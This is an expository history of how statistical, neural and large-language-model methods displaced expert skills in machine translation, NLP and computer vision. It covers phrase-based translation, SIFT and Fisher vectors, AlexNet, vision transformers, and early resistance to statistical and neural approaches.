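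In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the noisy-channel formula from its speech recognition work to translation, treating a French sentence as a distorted English one. The following year a conference reviewer dismissed the approach as not science. Mercer and Peter Brown left in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and at least ten former members of the group eventually worked there. Jelinek did not know whether they used any of the methods from IBM, because they wouldn't tell him.

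The linguistic parts that fitted the formula stayed in use for decades. Ney (2012), *The Statistical Approach to Speech Recognition and Natural Language Processing*, a lecture given forty years after IBM's group began, still includes a list of speech sounds and a pronunciation lexicon in the standard recogniser. The recogniser uses them with the language model to search for the best sentence. Ney also lists the usefulness of existing theories from phonetics and linguistics among the field's controversial issues.

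## Language researchers after 1990: statistical, neural and large language models

IBM's statistical methods displaced people who wrote grammar rules, and newer methods later displaced experts in the statistical methods. Translation is the clearest case, because researchers have entered rule-based, statistical and neural systems in the same yearly competition. Neural systems came to dominate the competition in 2015 and 2016. Large pretrained models then replaced much of the work of researchers who built a separate neural network for each language task.

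### Translating phrase by phrase

IBM's first translation systems worked from single words. By the early 2000s the leading statistical systems translated a few words at a time, in runs that researchers called phrases whether or not a grammarian would. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, describe such a system and compare several ways of building it. To choose an English translation of a German sentence, it scores each candidate as

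language model × phrase probabilities × reordering probabilities × ω^(number of English words)

The language model is a trigram model like IBM's. The phrase probabilities come from a phrase table, a long list of German phrases and their possible English equivalents. The reordering probabilities lower the score of translations that take phrases out of their German order. The factor ω, usually above 1, raises the score of longer translations, because the language model multiplies the score by another number below 1 for each extra word.

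To fill the phrase table, a builder needs parallel text, meaning the same text in two languages. Koehn and his co-authors used the proceedings of the European Parliament. One program guesses which German word goes with which English word, and then guesses again in the other direction. The builder reconciles the two sets of guesses with rules of thumb, and a second program collects every pair of phrases whose words match only each other. The probabilities are simple proportions. If the program has paired "there is" with some German phrase 1,000 times, and 400 of those were "es gibt", the probability of "es gibt" given "there is" is 0.4. (These counts are invented.)

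A third program, the decoder, translates by building the English sentence from left to right, one phrase at a time, while keeping track of which German words it has translated. There are far too many possible translations to try them all, so it keeps only the best partial ones at each stage, and a hundred proved to be enough.

Finally, the builder tunes the system by adjusting how much each part counts. In 2003 Och published a method that does this by directly maximising BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) credits this method with showing translation researchers that a good test can also guide training. The paper adds that people soon suspected BLEU of favouring phrase-based systems, because BLEU also works by matching phrases.

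Koehn and his co-authors tested whether grammar would help. They restricted the phrase table to phrases that form a grammatical unit, such as a noun with its article. This removed more than 80% of the entries and made the translations worse. Keeping all the phrases but giving the grammatical ones extra weight made no significant difference. For example, the German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") means "there is". Neither phrase is a grammatical unit, so a system restricted to such units can't pair them and will translate a very common expression badly.

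Much of the skill in this work was specific to the method. For example, the best rule of thumb for reconciling word matches depended on the language pair and the amount of text. Researchers were surprised to find that phrases of up to three words did about as well as longer ones. Someone who knew such things could save a team months of experiments, but only while phrase tables were in use.

### Franz Och's talk and the future of syntax

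Och joined Google in 2004 and gave an invited talk at a translation workshop the following year. Saphra and her co-authors describe the talk from the memory of one of them who attended. His main chart plotted accuracy against the amount of training text. Each doubling of the text brought a similar gain, and the last system had used more than a trillion words and over a thousand processor cores. Professors in the audience worried about grant applications they had already submitted, and doctoral students worried about their unfinished dissertations.

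Och had co-invented several of the main statistical methods, so this victory came from within the field. Google had mostly given a familiar kind of language model far more text. University groups could not build the best system for a time, but their knowledge of how to build one was still correct, and they caught up. Moses, a free phrase-based toolkit, came out in 2007, and KenLM, a program for handling large language models efficiently, in 2011. In 2013 a university group with modest hardware convincingly won the competition for translation into English.

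The researchers who tried to add grammar had less lasting success. Grammar often helped systems trained on small amounts of text, and Google tested the promising ideas at full scale. Yet Saphra and colleagues report that Google's statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when it was retired, and that this research produced no lasting inventions based on syntax or meaning. Their account is an expert summary and doesn't give results from Google's internal tests. *20 Years of WMT*, Koehn's 2025 talk on the history of the yearly competition, does include syntax-based models among the advances of the competition's first decade.

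Leading researchers expected more from syntax. One slide in Koehn's *20 Years of Statistical Machine Translation* (2009) is headed "The Future: Syntax", and most of its questions are about which kind of grammar to use. Koehn had helped to show six years earlier that a grammatical restriction made translation worse, but he also had a reason to expect grammar to matter. Twenty years after IBM's first translation paper, rule-based systems still won four of the nine language pairs in the comparison he presented, including German in both directions, although the commercial systems had had no chance to adapt to the test.

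Neural networks overtook both approaches within about seven years of that talk.

### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

The dates below come from Saphra and her co-authors and from Koehn's 2025 talk.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Researchers use a neural language model inside a statistical translation system, but few follow them |
| 2011 | Neural language models appear in the yearly competition |
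| 2013 | Researchers revive a 1997 design in which one network reads the sentence and another writes the translation |
| 2014 | A paper on adding a neural network to a statistical system wins a best-paper award at the field's main conference |
| 2015–2016 | Neural systems sweep the competition |
| 2016 | Google Translate switches to a neural system |

The older method did not fail for lack of text. Koehn notes that the 2014 competition included a language model trained on 976 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred times as many as he gives for OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Saphra and her co-authors attribute the success of neural networks mostly to graphics chips, which made it practical to train large ones.

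A neural translator learns the whole job from pairs of sentences, so it needs no phrase table, rules of thumb for filling one or separate reordering model. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the new system made about 60% fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based one on several popular language pairs, when people compared the translations side by side. This was the company's own test, but Google replaced a working product based on it, and the competition results also favored neural systems.

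The neural system still needed an adjustment for length, which ω had provided in the phrase-based system. It also needed a penalty for leaving part of the sentence untranslated because, unlike the phrase-based decoder, it kept no record of which words it had translated. A translation specialist would have known to look for both problems, though the remedies were new.

Research on statistical translation faded quickly, and neural systems did not use the Moses decoder, but the parallel texts, test sets and yearly competition remained in use. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it on translation, using the competition's 2014 test sets. Koehn also credits translation research with byte pair encoding, which splits rare words into common pieces, and back-translation, in which a machine translates real text backwards to create extra training examples. Builders of large language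 models use both techniques. Koehn has spent his career in translation and has an interest in claiming credit for the field, but the transformer's origin is not in dispute.

Neural systems designed only for translation later lost their lead too. Large language models appeared in the competition as an alternative in 2023, and by November 2025, according to Koehn, essentially all entries used them.

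### BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Outside translation, the change came in three steps. The first was BERT, a pretrained transformer that Google released in October 2018. Researchers could fine-tune it for almost any task, and it soon broke records on many of them. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) found that 46.7% of the papers published in 2021 in the field's main archive cited BERT. No other paper came close to that share in any year, though not all the papers that cited BERT used it. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine, which interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, that a great many projects were abandoned when BERT came out.

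In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor and could often do a new task from a few lines of instructions. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He concluded that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes this as a "career-existential crisis". He had helped organise the translation competition in its statistical years, so he had already seen one method replace another.

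Callison-Burch's estimate is a quick judgement from trying the model out, and he didn't report a test. Repeating a result is also easier than getting it the first time, because someone has already chosen the problem and found out what a good answer looks like. But he had supervised those dissertations himself, so he knew them well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale University, says a rival often makes a single project pointless, but ChatGPT made entire types of research pointless. A week later, people at one of the main conferences asked whether it would be the last. Nazneen Rajani had just given a keynote there when her manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told her that the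 company had dismissed some of its researchers. She could stay if she worked on training large models or on teaching them to follow instructions.

Word counts in papers suggest a more gradual break than the interviews describe, with language models already spreading through the literature before papers began to focus on them. Zhu and Rzeszotarski, who tracked the rising share of conference papers that mention language models, also counted how often each paper used the term. Until 2022, the average count per paper rose only as fast as the share of papers did. By the end of 2023, it was 168% higher than that trend would predict, and it had nearly doubled in the last six months.

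Researchers who lost their topic did not usually lose their career. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, says that students well into their dissertations had to change direction sharply, but that nobody he knew quit, though some became cynical or stopped trying very hard. Rajani worked on an open version of ChatGPT's training method, which later helped her raise money for a start-up. Michael moved into research on making AI systems do what people intend. Callison-Burch says tenure helps. This group includes only people a magazine could find and who were willing to talk, so it probably leaves out many who did worse.

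### What the field expected in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It reports the answers of 327 people who had published at least two papers at NLP conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed how many others would.

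When asked whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, 17% of respondents agreed. Respondents' average guess was 47%, the largest error in the survey. Half agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents underestimated support for these last three views by 12 to 19 percentage points.

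ChatGPT did not prove the 83% wrong. The statement covered any important problem and allowed only techniques that already existed, so a person could reject it and still expect a very capable chatbot. Developers have also added a good deal besides scale since then, including much more reinforcement learning. The prediction about 2030 is easier to check. Michael and his co-authors already found it doubtful, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet its condition.

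The sample was also uneven. Almost three-quarters of respondents worked at universities and 58% in the United States, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. Even so, about half of these active specialists expected linguistic structure to be needed again, after a decade in which the leading systems had used less and less of it. Koehn had made a similar forecast in 2009.

### Whether it was a paradigm shift

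Quanta's interviewees disagreed about whether this was a paradigm shift. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen who answered as a linguist, thinks it was not. She says that since about 2013 researchers have trained a system on a large amount of text in the hope that what it learns will help with something else, and that this principle has not changed. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, thinks the sign of a paradigm shift is that people stop asking questions they once considered important. He used to work a lot on sentiment classification, the film-review task, and says such questions have become peripheral. McCoy partly agrees, but points out that people still apply neural networks to datasets just to see what happens, only with larger networks and datasets.

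If a paradigm consists of a field's methods, problems and standards, Rogers and Potts are mostly talking about different parts of it. She is right that the basic method has a long history, and he is right that the problems have changed. Standards have changed too. Researchers now publish studies of commercial models whose training data they cannot inspect, a practice some of them considered unscientific when GPT-3 appeared. For a person's expertise, the change in problems may matter most. A specialist in sentiment classification could understand large language models well and still find that few colleagues needed a better sentiment classifier.

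The 26 researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 described a cycle that repeats every few years. A new method arrives, many people quickly apply it to every available task, and then they focus on its flaws until another method appears. Several thought the current cycle had concentrated the field on fewer methods than before. Shared software had also made some skills less necessary. One interviewee recalled spending about 90% of their time rewriting other people's programs from scratch, and others said new students now needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months.

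### What linguists still contribute

In *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2025), three computational linguists argue that their knowledge still matters, mainly for testing systems, working with languages that have little text, and studying the models themselves. They concede that linguistics is no longer central to building practical systems, and that many of today's systems might look much the same without it. They found no built-in assumptions about grammar in the published account of how Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model.

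Testing has become harder as systems have improved, because mistakes are harder to notice in fluent text. Saphra and her colleagues report that raters tend to put fluency ahead of accuracy. In one study they cite, only ratings by professional translators put translation systems in the correct order, and ratings by casual online workers did not. IBM's group had hoped its annotators' errors would cancel out, but a bias that raters share does not. Automatic scores have a similar weakness. In a 2021 competition, most of them did not properly penalise a translation that turned a statement into its opposite.

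Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages don't have the amount of text that large language models need. Opitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had to translate a language using a grammar book written by one linguist. Even the largest model did considerably worse than a linguist who knew the language only from the same book. The study dates from 2024 and models have improved a lot since, so that gap may have narrowed, but the experiment still relied on a linguist to write the book.

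Knowledge about a language's speakers matters too. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta about a plan to have models work in English and then translate the result. She said a maths problem about dividing a key lime pie can be translated into correct Hindi, but most people in India don't know what a key lime pie is.

Opitz and his co-authors weaken the argument by defining linguistics broadly enough to include translation and language teaching. The study of ratings is good evidence for the value of professional translators, who may know little linguistic theory, but weaker evidence for the value of knowing how to write a formal grammar, the skill that statistical methods displaced.

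Formal grammar is useful for studying models. Researchers use its terms to describe what a network has learned, and they can trace when in training the network learns a rule by testing it on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. McCoy says experiments can now test questions that linguists once treated as largely philosophical. But one of Gururaja's interviewees described colleagues from linguistics departments who left the field because they felt alienated by its focus on machine learning. McCoy has stayed and works on AI because he thinks it matters, though he says he would be happiest studying interesting corners of grammar.

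## Hand-designed features in computer vision

Researchers in image recognition switched methods faster than those in translation did. Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on features that people had refined over about thirty years. That year a neural network won the field's main contest by a wide margin, and two years later almost every team that entered used one.

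ImageNet is a collection of photographs that online workers sorted by what they show. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly competition with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is the organisers' account of it. A program lists five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which the correct category is not among the five. Each photograph has a single label but may show several things, so allowing five guesses keeps a program from losing points for naming a real object that nobody labelled.

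### A leading classifier of 2011

A team from Xerox's European research centre won the 2011 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 25.8%. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes the team's method in detail. It chose patches of the image, described each patch, pooled the descriptions and applied a linear classifier.

Descriptions of hand-designed vision systems often start with keypoints, spots that a program can find again in another photograph of the same object. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) gives the standard way to find them, as part of a method called SIFT. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring copies from each other to make a stack of layers. It keeps any pixel whose value is higher than all 26 of its neighbours or lower than all of them, counting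 eight around it and nine in each adjacent layer. Then it discards faint points and points on straight edges, which are hard to place exactly. In one of Lowe's photographs, this left 536 of 832 candidates.

The Xerox group skipped the step of picking points. Its program took patches of 24 by 24 pixels every four pixels across the image, at five sizes, which gave about 10,000 patches per photograph. On PASCAL VOC 2007, an older test with 20 categories, the program scored 52.9 with patches that didn't overlap and 61.8 with the dense grid. The score is average precision, which runs to 100 and falls when a program ranks wrong images above right ones. Lowe's skill at picking good points was therefore already becoming less useful for classification before neural networks arrived, because computers had become fast enough to measure patches across the whole image.

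### The arithmetic of one histogram

The second step kept Lowe's description of a patch, which records the directions in which brightness changes. For each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one to get *a*, and does the same vertically to get *b*. The size of the change is √(a² + b²). Its direction is the angle whose tangent is b/a, and the signs of *a* and *b* determine the quadrant. The program then adds the size to the bin for that direction in a histogram of eight bins, each covering 45 degrees.

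Here are four pixels with invented values:

| a | b | Size | Direction | Added to the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 53° | 41 to the 45° bin, 9 to the 90° bin |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 90° | 20 to the 90° bin |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 45° | 14 to the 45° bin |
| −6 | 0 | 6 | 180° | 6 to the 180° bin |

The first pixel's gradient points 8 degrees past 45, which is 18% of the way to the next bin, so that bin gets 18% of the gradient's size. Without this sharing, a tiny rotation could move a pixel's entire contribution from one bin to another. The finished histogram has 55 in the 45° bin, 29 in the 90° bin, 6 in the 180° bin and nothing in the other five. Brightness in this patch mostly rises towards the upper right.

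Each histogram covers 16 pixels and gives less weight to those far from the centre of the patch. Sixteen histograms of eight numbers each, arranged in a 4 by 4 grid, form a 128-number description. If the whole scene gets brighter by a fixed amount, the differences between pixels stay the same. If the contrast doubles, all 128 numbers double, and the program cancels this by scaling them to a vector length of 1. It then caps each number at 0.2 and rescales, so that glare on one edge can't dominate.

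Lowe found the value of 0.2 by experimenting with photographs of the same objects under different lighting. He also tried other grids and numbers of directions, and found that going beyond a 4 by 4 grid and eight directions could make matching worse. Some of the design came from neuroscience. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle, even if its position shifts slightly. A model of such cells by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio had recognised objects turned by 20 degrees 94% of the time, compared with 35% when edges had to line up exactly.

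### Pooling and classifying

The third step turns 10,000 descriptions into one list of numbers for the whole photograph. The program first compresses each description from 128 numbers to 64 with a standard statistical method. It then compares the patches with 256 typical patches, computed beforehand from about a million examples.

An earlier method, the bag of visual words, counted how many patches belonged to each kind, much as a film-review classifier counts words. A Fisher vector also records how the patches differ from the typical one. For patch kind *k*, and for each of the 64 numbers *x* in a description, the program calculates

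(1 / (T√w)) × Σ γ (x − μ) / σ

Here *T* is the number of patches, *w* is how common kind *k* is in general, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *x* for that kind. The sum runs over all the patches, and γ is the probability that a patch belongs to kind *k*. If two patches certainly belong to it and lie one and two standard deviations above the mean, a count gives 2, while the sum gives a shift of 3. A similar formula measures whether the patches are more or less spread out than usual. With 256 kinds, 64 numbers and two formulas, this gives 32,768 values. The group computed these for the whole image and for its top, middle and bottom thirds, which makes 131,072.

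Three adjustments to this step raised the score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 49.6 for the 2007 version of the method to 61.8:

| Version | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Fisher vector of 2007 | 49.6 |
| With the three horizontal strips added | 51.5 |
| With the vector scaled to length 1 | 54.2 |
| With each value replaced by its square root, keeping the sign | 57.9 |
| With all three | 61.8 |

The square root corrects for the formula's mistaken assumption that patches are independent. A photograph of a brick wall contains thousands of nearly identical patches, and taking the root keeps them from counting thousands of times, much as ignoring repeated words did for film reviews.

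In the last step, a linear support vector machine for each category multiplies the 131,072 values by weights and adds them up. Storage was the difficulty at this stage, because at four bytes per value the vectors for 1.2 million photographs would fill about 630 gigabytes. The group compressed them by a factor of 32 with little loss of accuracy.

Much of this work required skill built up over years. Lowe traces keypoints to work on stereo vision in 1981, and published the first version of SIFT in 1999. Perronnin applied Fisher vectors to images in 2007 and kept improving them for several years. Lowe expected future systems to combine many types of feature, and for a while he was right, since the winners of the 2007 and 2008 PASCAL contests did so.

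Only the last step learned from the category labels. If the program confused two breeds of dog, training could change the weights on the 131,072 values but not how SIFT measured fur.

### What AlexNet did instead

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. It is a convolutional network that takes the colour values of an image's pixels as input. Each of the 96 filters in its first layer has 363 weights, one for each colour value in an 11-by-11-pixel square. For each filter, the program multiplies the values by the weights, adds the products, moves the square along and repeats. Four more convolutional layers process the results in the same way, and three fully connected layers then produce a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

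Training adjusts all 60 million weights together, so when the network confuses two breeds of dog, the correction changes the filters as well as the final decision. The 2012 paper on the network, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows that after training, many first-layer filters respond to edges at a particular angle and others to patches of colour. Training had produced something similar to Lowe's edge directions. The network's advantage presumably came from the later layers, where people knew much less about what to measure.

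A Fisher vector classifier at the settings above would have 131 million weights, 131,072 for each of 1,000 categories. That is more than AlexNet had, so AlexNet did not win simply by having more weights.

The network still needed skilled people. Its builders trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for gaming, and reduced the training step size by hand whenever progress stopped. They switched off random units during training, a technique called dropout, to reduce overfitting. They also trained on random 224 × 224 pixel crops of 256 × 256 images, and on mirror images of those crops, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. The paper reports that the network overfitted badly without this data augmentation.

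### The contest results

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's error was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's data, against 26.2% for the next team. The figure usually given for AlexNet is 15.3%, but that entry also trained on extra ImageNet photographs, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

| Year | Winner and method | Top-5 error | Next team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC: SIFT and other hand-designed features | 28.2% | 33.6% |
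| 2011 | Xerox: Fisher vectors | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Toronto: AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai: several convolutional networks | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google: a deeper convolutional network | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a team from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors and did no better than the 2011 winner. The organisers replaced 90 of the categories between the two contests, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but hand-designed features seem to have stopped improving.

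In 2012, one of the six teams in the ImageNet challenge used a deep convolutional network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries did so in 2013, when 24 teams took part, and almost all of the 36 teams did in 2014, but they don't give exact counts. The change was quick for a field whose conferences had recently been rejecting papers on neural networks.

These figures measure adoption among contest entrants, and the contest more than doubled in size in 2013, so many of the adopters were newcomers. Yousefi and Collins's study of vision abstracts suggests that the wider field took longer.

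Some of the people who lost in 2012 also changed methods fast. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford entered Fisher vectors that year and got 27.0% error. In 2014 they entered networks with up to 19 layers, got 7.3% and won the contest for locating an object in the image. The Tokyo group did less well, with 24.4% error in 2013 and 18.3% in 2014, still above AlexNet's 2012 figure. The lists for 2013 and 2014 include no team from Xerox.

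### What carried over

Data was the most valuable thing to survive the switch to neural networks. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs, collected by people who were not working on neural networks in particular. Their skill at getting reliable labels from thousands of online workers was as useful after 2012 as before. The rules of the ImageNet contest followed those of PASCAL VOC, which had run since 2005.

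Knowledge of which changes leave an object the same also survived, but builders now applied it to the training data instead of the feature. Lowe designed SIFT to withstand rotation, stretching, brightening and noise, and he tested whether it still found the same points after making these changes to 32 photographs. AlexNet's training data included shifted and reflected copies of images, from which the network learned to tolerate those changes. Others had done this with handwritten digits in the 1990s. Choosing suitable changes takes some domain knowledge, since a mirrored dog is still a dog but a mirrored "b" is a "d".

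Programs that find every object in a photograph kept their overall structure when learned features replaced hand-designed ones. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team won the contest for locating objects with a method called selective search, which proposes regions that may contain objects. The team described each region with SIFT features, pooled them and applied a support vector machine. R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues published in 2014, kept the proposed regions and the support vector machines but took its features from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It scored 53.7 on PASCAL VOC 2010, compared with 35.1 for a system that used the same proposals and hand-designed features. Part of the improvement came from a new step that adjusted the boxes around objects.

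The Amsterdam team's winning entry in the 2013 object detection contest used hand-designed colour features within selective search, then adjusted the scores with a convolutional network. A year later, R-CNN was the basis of the winning entry among teams that used only the contest's data. A detection specialist could therefore replace one part of the method and keep working, at least for a while. In 2015 a successor, Faster R-CNN, used a network to propose the regions as well, replacing selective search.

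Knowledge of geometry has lasted longest, because the laws that govern how a solid object appears from two positions don't depend on how a program finds matching points. Scholarpedia's *Scale Invariant Feature Transform* lists robotics and matching between several views among SIFT's uses. COLMAP, a widely used program that reconstructs a scene from photographs, has used SIFT by default to find matching points, and researchers have used its reconstructions to train networks that do the same job. According to Brown University, two such networks, DUSt3R and VGGT, were trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and three-dimensional points.

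One of the main arguments in vision in 2026 is about how long this knowledge will stay useful. The Brown essay agrees that many tasks once considered fundamental have turned out to be what Girshick calls "fake tasks", but it disputes Sitzmann's suggestion that vision may become part of systems trained to act. Engineers use cameras to measure objects and scientists use them to record animal behaviour, and neither use requires a robot to act. The essay also argues that robot hands will need three-dimensional data to learn from, because ordinary video doesn't show enough about contact between fingers and objects. Nobody has yet built a robot hand with that much dexterity, so this remains a forecast.

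### Convolution as built-in knowledge

AlexNet displaced hand-designed features, but convolution is also a human design, as Brooks pointed out in reply to Sutton. It builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and it reduces the number of weights a network needs. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights, but it would have roughly 40 billion if each of its units had a separate weight for every colour value in the image.

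In 2020 the Google paper *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* tested whether a network could work with little built-in knowledge of images. Its model, the vision transformer, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and processes them like words in a sentence. It has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours. When trained only on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million photographs, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million photographs, it beat them.

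The result fits Sutton's argument well, because the built-in assumption helped when data were scarce and became unnecessary when they were plentiful. It is weaker support for his claim that such assumptions get in the way. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on an even larger collection, with about as much computing as vision transformers use, and got similar accuracy. This suggests that the assumption does little harm even at large scale.

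Developers have mostly chosen transformers for the largest models anyway, partly because the same design can handle text. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, is a vision transformer with about 7 billion weights, trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta also released smaller convolutional networks trained to imitate the large model, for use where computing power is limited. Knowing how to arrange convolutional layers was thus the central skill of the field for about eight years from 2012. In 2026 it is still useful, but mainly for small devices and small collections of images.

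### Whether the old methods had a fair test

Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, argue that part of the gap between older methods and trained networks came from the photographs in the standard collections. In their view, each older method works well only within certain camera settings, and most of those photographs were taken with other settings. Networks trained on the collections had the advantage of learning from the same kind of photograph they were tested on.

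In experiments from 2011, Tsotsos and a colleague photographed scenes with eight shutter speeds and eight levels of gain (the amplification of the camera's signal). They tested whether five methods for finding keypoints or similar regions still found the same ones when the settings and the lighting changed. Each method did well in its own range of settings, and automatic exposure gave some of the worst results. A second set of experiments used 2,240 photographs of five kinds of object to compare two older detectors with two based on convolutional networks. Performance again depended on the settings, but the pattern was less orderly.

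For the third set of experiments, Tsotsos and colleagues recovered the camera settings for 59% of the training images in COCO, a common collection for training detectors. Nearly 90% of these photographs had very short exposures and low or moderate sensitivity to light. Four modern networks scored about as well as published results on these common settings and erratically on the rare ones. The first set of experiments suggests that the older methods do best at settings that hardly occur in COCO, so the team concludes that these methods "never had a chance".

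That conclusion goes well beyond the experiments, which did not compare networks with the older methods on photographs taken at the older methods' best settings. Tsotsos and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the scatter may have come from having few images at the rare settings. They claim only that the gap would "perhaps" have been smaller.

The argument is especially weak for the ImageNet contest. The 2011 experiments tested methods for finding keypoints, but the Xerox group measured patches on a regular grid instead. Oxford's 2012 entry also used densely placed SIFT features. Nearly everything else in the Fisher vector method, from the typical kinds of patch to the final weights, came from training photographs, so it could also adapt to the contest's camera settings. Only SIFT was fixed, and Lowe had designed it to cancel simple changes in brightness and contrast. Camera settings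 might still explain a small part of the ten-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

The more modest claim, that camera settings matter and vision researchers neglect them, has held up better. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek and colleagues chose the settings for each scene based on a trained network's confidence in its answer, which made the network more accurate. A builder who understands exposure and sensors can therefore still improve a recognition system, even though it no longer uses the features Tsotsos and his colleagues defended.

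## Why established researchers resisted, and who replaced them

Some of the vision researchers who lost to a neural network in 2012 entered networks of their own two years later. Yet reviewers in the same field had been turning down papers on neural networks until shortly before. People often call this resistance and blame age or vested interests, but the word covers three attitudes that reflect differently on a person's judgement:

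- Justified doubt: the evidence of the time favoured the old method, or was too thin to favour either.
- Committed doubt: the evidence left the question open, and the doubter fell back on a preference for their own method or their own idea of good research.
- Refusal: the evidence had come in, and the doubter still rejected the new method.

Someone can doubt a new method for good reasons and still turn out to be wrong. Justified doubt and refusal are hard to tell apart from a distance, since a person can go from the first to the second by repeating the same opinion for ten years.

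### The 1988 translation review

In 1988 IBM's group sent its first results on statistical translation to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek quotes part of an anonymous review dated 1 March. The reviewer noted that Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had recognised the statistical approach in 1949, but claimed that by 1950 everyone had seen it was a mistake. The reviewer also wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was outside the conference's scope.

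In the extract, the reviewer doesn't discuss how good the translations were. The appeal to history is also weak, because in 1950 the world had only a handful of computers and no large collection of machine-readable translated text, so nobody could have tried the idea properly. The reviewer could have justifiably doubted that the statistical method would soon beat existing systems, since even twenty years later rule-based systems still beat statistical ones on some language pairs. The objection to crude force is a case of committed doubt, because it concerns what counts as science, and better translations wouldn't have answered it.

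"A Statistical Approach to Language Translation", a paper by the group, appears in the 1988 proceedings, so the organisers seem to have accepted some version of it, although Jelinek calls the text a rejection and people usually tell the story that way. Other researchers were already paying attention to the group's methods. The group had taught courses on them in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986, and Jelinek gave a keynote speech at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 1990.

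### The perceptron dispute

Neural networks had faced more damaging doubt two decades earlier. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, began developing the perceptron, a neural network for recognising images, in 1957. The US Navy supplied much of the money. In 1958 the New York Times reported that a machine able to identify its surroundings without human training was about a year away. In *Neurons Spike Back*, a history of the rivalry between neural networks and other kinds of AI, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) blame such publicity for part of the later disappointment.

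Marvin Minsky built a neural network as a student in 1951. By the 1960s he was at MIT and a leader of symbolic AI, the approach that represents knowledge as symbols and rules and that later produced expert systems. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks can and cannot compute. The best-known example of a function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

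Take a single unit that outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must meet four conditions:

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

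A middle layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. But nobody at the time had a good general method for training the middle units. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this the field's "reverse salient", historians' term for the lagging part of a technology that holds back the rest.

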